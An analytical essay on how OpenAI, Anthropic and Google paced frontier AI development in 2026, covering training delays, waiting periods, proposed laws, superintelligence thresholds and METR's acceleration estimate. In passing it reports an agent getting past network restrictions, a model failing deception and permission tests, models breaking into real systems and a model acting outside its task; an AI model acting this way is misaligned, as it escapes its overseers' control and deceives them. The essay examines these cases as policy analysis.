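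On 14 September, Altman wrote that older safety policies concentrated on finished models and that attention now had to move to training. He said OpenAI was writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that a run is safe, before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expected to improve a model's capabilities significantly. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he also said the public deserved assurance that American AI companies would act responsibly. But he did not promise that progress would become slow: "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'."

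### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because Amodei thinks people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that people could build powerful AI safely.

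Anthropic is using the delay to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is moving well over 100 people to that work, many from the teams that train and run models, and has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Smaller research projects continue. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

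He argued that six weeks is "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Measuring it against the gap between developers is reasonable. By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight Chinese model was about three months behind the best public closed model, so six weeks is roughly half that lead.

Anthropic also delayed the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the delays costly, but notes that the company had continued to update Mythos and Fable. The delays could still be costly if Anthropic has a model better than Fable 5.2 that it is not selling. Customers wouldn't know about such a model, so this hold is much harder to observe than the one on Mythos in April.

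#### How much a waiting period slows research

Anthropic's most original commitment is to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. If the rule had applied when staff first got Mythos Preview, on 24 February, they could not have used it for capabilities research until 10 March. Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Under that law, the wait for Mythos Preview would have ended between late April and late May.

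A wait delays research by less than its own length, because researchers carry on with the previous model in the meantime. If the new model lets them work $s$ times as fast as the old one, a wait of $w$ days sets them back by

$$\text{delay} = w\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

When a new model speeds up research by 20%, Anthropic loses only about two days of progress by waiting 14 days, and a 60-to-90-day wait loses 10 to 15 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the losses are 7 days and 30 to 45 days. The rule therefore slows sudden jumps much more than ordinary progress, which it affects little.

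That makes it better suited to preventing a fast takeoff than to satisfying voters who think AI is moving too fast today. The runaway growth Ord describes needs ever shorter gaps between generations of models, and a compulsory wait would keep each gap at 60 days or more. Progress could still be very fast, and a company could get round the rule by calling a large improvement a small one, but people would at least have time between generations to notice if something had gone wrong.

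#### The proposed law

Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation:

1. **Risk assessments**, covering models that companies use internally as well as those they sell.
2. **Testing and auditing** by government agencies or by organisations they license.
3. **Embedded evaluators**, as he had proposed in September.
4. **A speed limit** to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI), including the 60-to-90-day wait.
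5. **Pacing the frontier**, with power to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

He also wrote that a federal law should set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points.

This was tougher than what Anthropic had sought in private. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been showing congressional staff. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state disclosure rules. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state laws. Tech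 Trenches considers the private draft the better guide to what Anthropic wants. But the criticism may have changed the company's position, which would be a modest example of outside opinion affecting its stance on legislation, though not a release. Amodei had already opposed an attempt to override state laws in 2025, so the second essay partly returned to his earlier view.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

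Within hours, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

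The statement addresses superintelligence directly, whereas most of what the companies said in 2026 was about speed. It says OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Altman and Brockman also want many companies to succeed, with no single winner. Shared thresholds could work against that goal if only the current leaders help set them.

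OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of words in a test text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. If the model gave every correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10, as if it were always choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how its figure had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same.

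Companies need a common measure of speed to agree on a speed limit, but perplexity has serious gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that it is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code.

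If GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sold, was built on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled, as OpenAI's plans suggest, the two would have had identical perplexity after pretraining. Whatever made GPT-6.1 unacceptable would have arisen later, so this measure also could not have detected it. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, and it would have to rely mainly on those tests in a case like this.

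The statement also sets no first threshold and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei would give those jobs to the government. In a post that accompanied the statement, Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### Evidence that development was speeding up

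METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, the Associated Press reported on 5 November (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff between 12 August and 29 October.

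Tech Trenches reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, mostly to assist researchers rather than to work alone. METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so readers cannot check much of this. Progress on well-specified tasks also may not carry over to messier work, and the Tech Trenches writer, a customer, often found the newest Claude worse than the one before.

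Even so, the estimate puts six weeks into perspective. Suppose, generously, that the delay stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks, after which it continued at $s$ times last year's pace. It would catch up with where last year's pace would have taken it after

$$t = \frac{6s}{s-1} \text{ weeks}$$

from the start of the delay. With $s = 2$ that is 12 weeks. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 it is 26 weeks, and at 3 it is 9. A single delay of this size would slow Anthropic compared with its rivals, but by the spring of 2027 it would probably still be ahead of where its 2025 pace would have put it.

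METR's work shows that Anthropic was accelerating during the weeks when Amodei, its chief executive, was asking the industry to slow down. The work ended before the delay began, so it can't show whether the delay succeeded. Amodei does not really dispute that Anthropic was accelerating. AI's growing contribution to AI research was his main reason for wanting a speed limit, and in the second essay he concedes that being in the lead "also accelerates the field". He argues in his defence that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices.

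Google showed less sign of slowing. It released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, and the last of them replaced Argon, which had been public for only five weeks. Six weeks after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that Carbon "shows the pace at which we're pushing the frontier". Google responded to safety worries by widening access in steps. Pichai promised to release Carbon "gradually + responsibly", and The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that selected cybersecurity companies got it first. This restricted stage lasted 13 days for Argon, compared with nine weeks for Mythos in the spring.

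Google also reported testing Neon for the kinds of behavior that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) reports that in Google's safety evaluations, Neon acted outside its assigned task 0.09% of the time and passed 99.2% of an honesty test. If those figures carry over to ordinary use, Google had less reason than OpenAI to hold its model back. The companies use different tests, so nobody knows whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have passed Google's.

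### Whether anyone can check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin. Tech Trenches objects that the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and that it decides for itself when the safety work is good enough. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word on the 14-day wait, because the company decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research, and it has not promised to publish a log of which jobs used the new model.

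The objection is right about the public, but it doesn't justify disbelieving the delay. Anthropic's prospectus had disclosed a delay, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Even Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who could check in January whether a large run has started. Their findings would be more convincing if they could publish them without the company's redactions.

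Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. If companies can't verify each other's pauses, each has to assume that the others are still working, which makes its own pause harder to justify.

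Altman's promise is also hard to check. He defined pacing as accepting slower progress than might otherwise be possible, and almost any speed fits that definition because outsiders don't know how fast OpenAI could have gone. They therefore can't tell from the number of launches, nine in twelve weeks, whether OpenAI kept the promise.

### What prompted each decision

| What the company slowed | For how long | Stated reason | Can outsiders check it? | Sign that opinion mattered |
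|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning, summer | Two weeks | Security and monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in | No | None |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | 17 to 47 days until its successor | Failed tests on deception and permission | Yes, that it is not on sale; not the test results | Weak: OpenAI explained the decision publicly |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use, September | Less than eight weeks | An agent got past network restrictions | Not directly | Weak: Altman had just said the public deserved assurance |
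| Google: general release of Argon | 13 days | Testing safeguards with cyber defenders first | Yes | None |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Security and alignment; no specific incident | Only evaluators with access | Possible: it followed the September outcry |
| Anthropic: using new models to build the next | 14 days per model | Preventing recursive self-improvement (RSI) | Only evaluators with access | None |
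| Anthropic: general release of some models | Until misuse detection improves | Misuse | Hardly | None |

The risk alone seems enough to explain OpenAI's decisions. The company stopped training after an agent escaped, and it didn't sell a model that failed its tests. Public opinion may have influenced how openly it discussed these decisions. Jain told reporters that the company sets an extremely high bar for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News. A company under investigation for break-ins benefits from being seen to hold something back. This would give OpenAI a reason to publicise a cancellation, but it wouldn't explain the cancellation itself.

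Amodei's second essay describes one way attitudes outside a company can change what it does. He tells new recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals. If Amodei is right, a few dozen sought-after engineers may have more influence over safety practices than a majority of voters, but he gives no example of this kind of pressure delaying a model.

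Anthropic's training delay is the hardest decision to attribute to risk alone, because Amodei said no specific concern had prompted it. Anthropic disclosed the delay on 26 October, after Coxon's resignation, the public outcry that followed and the White House accord, and while it was preparing to sell shares. Any of these could have contributed. So could the company's discovery over the summer that its models had broken into real systems, or the evidence that AI was speeding up its research. January will provide a better test, because extending the delay while OpenAI and Google keep launching models would be a bigger sacrifice than Anthropic has made so far. If it does extend the delay, its records of why would be better evidence of its reasons than another essay.
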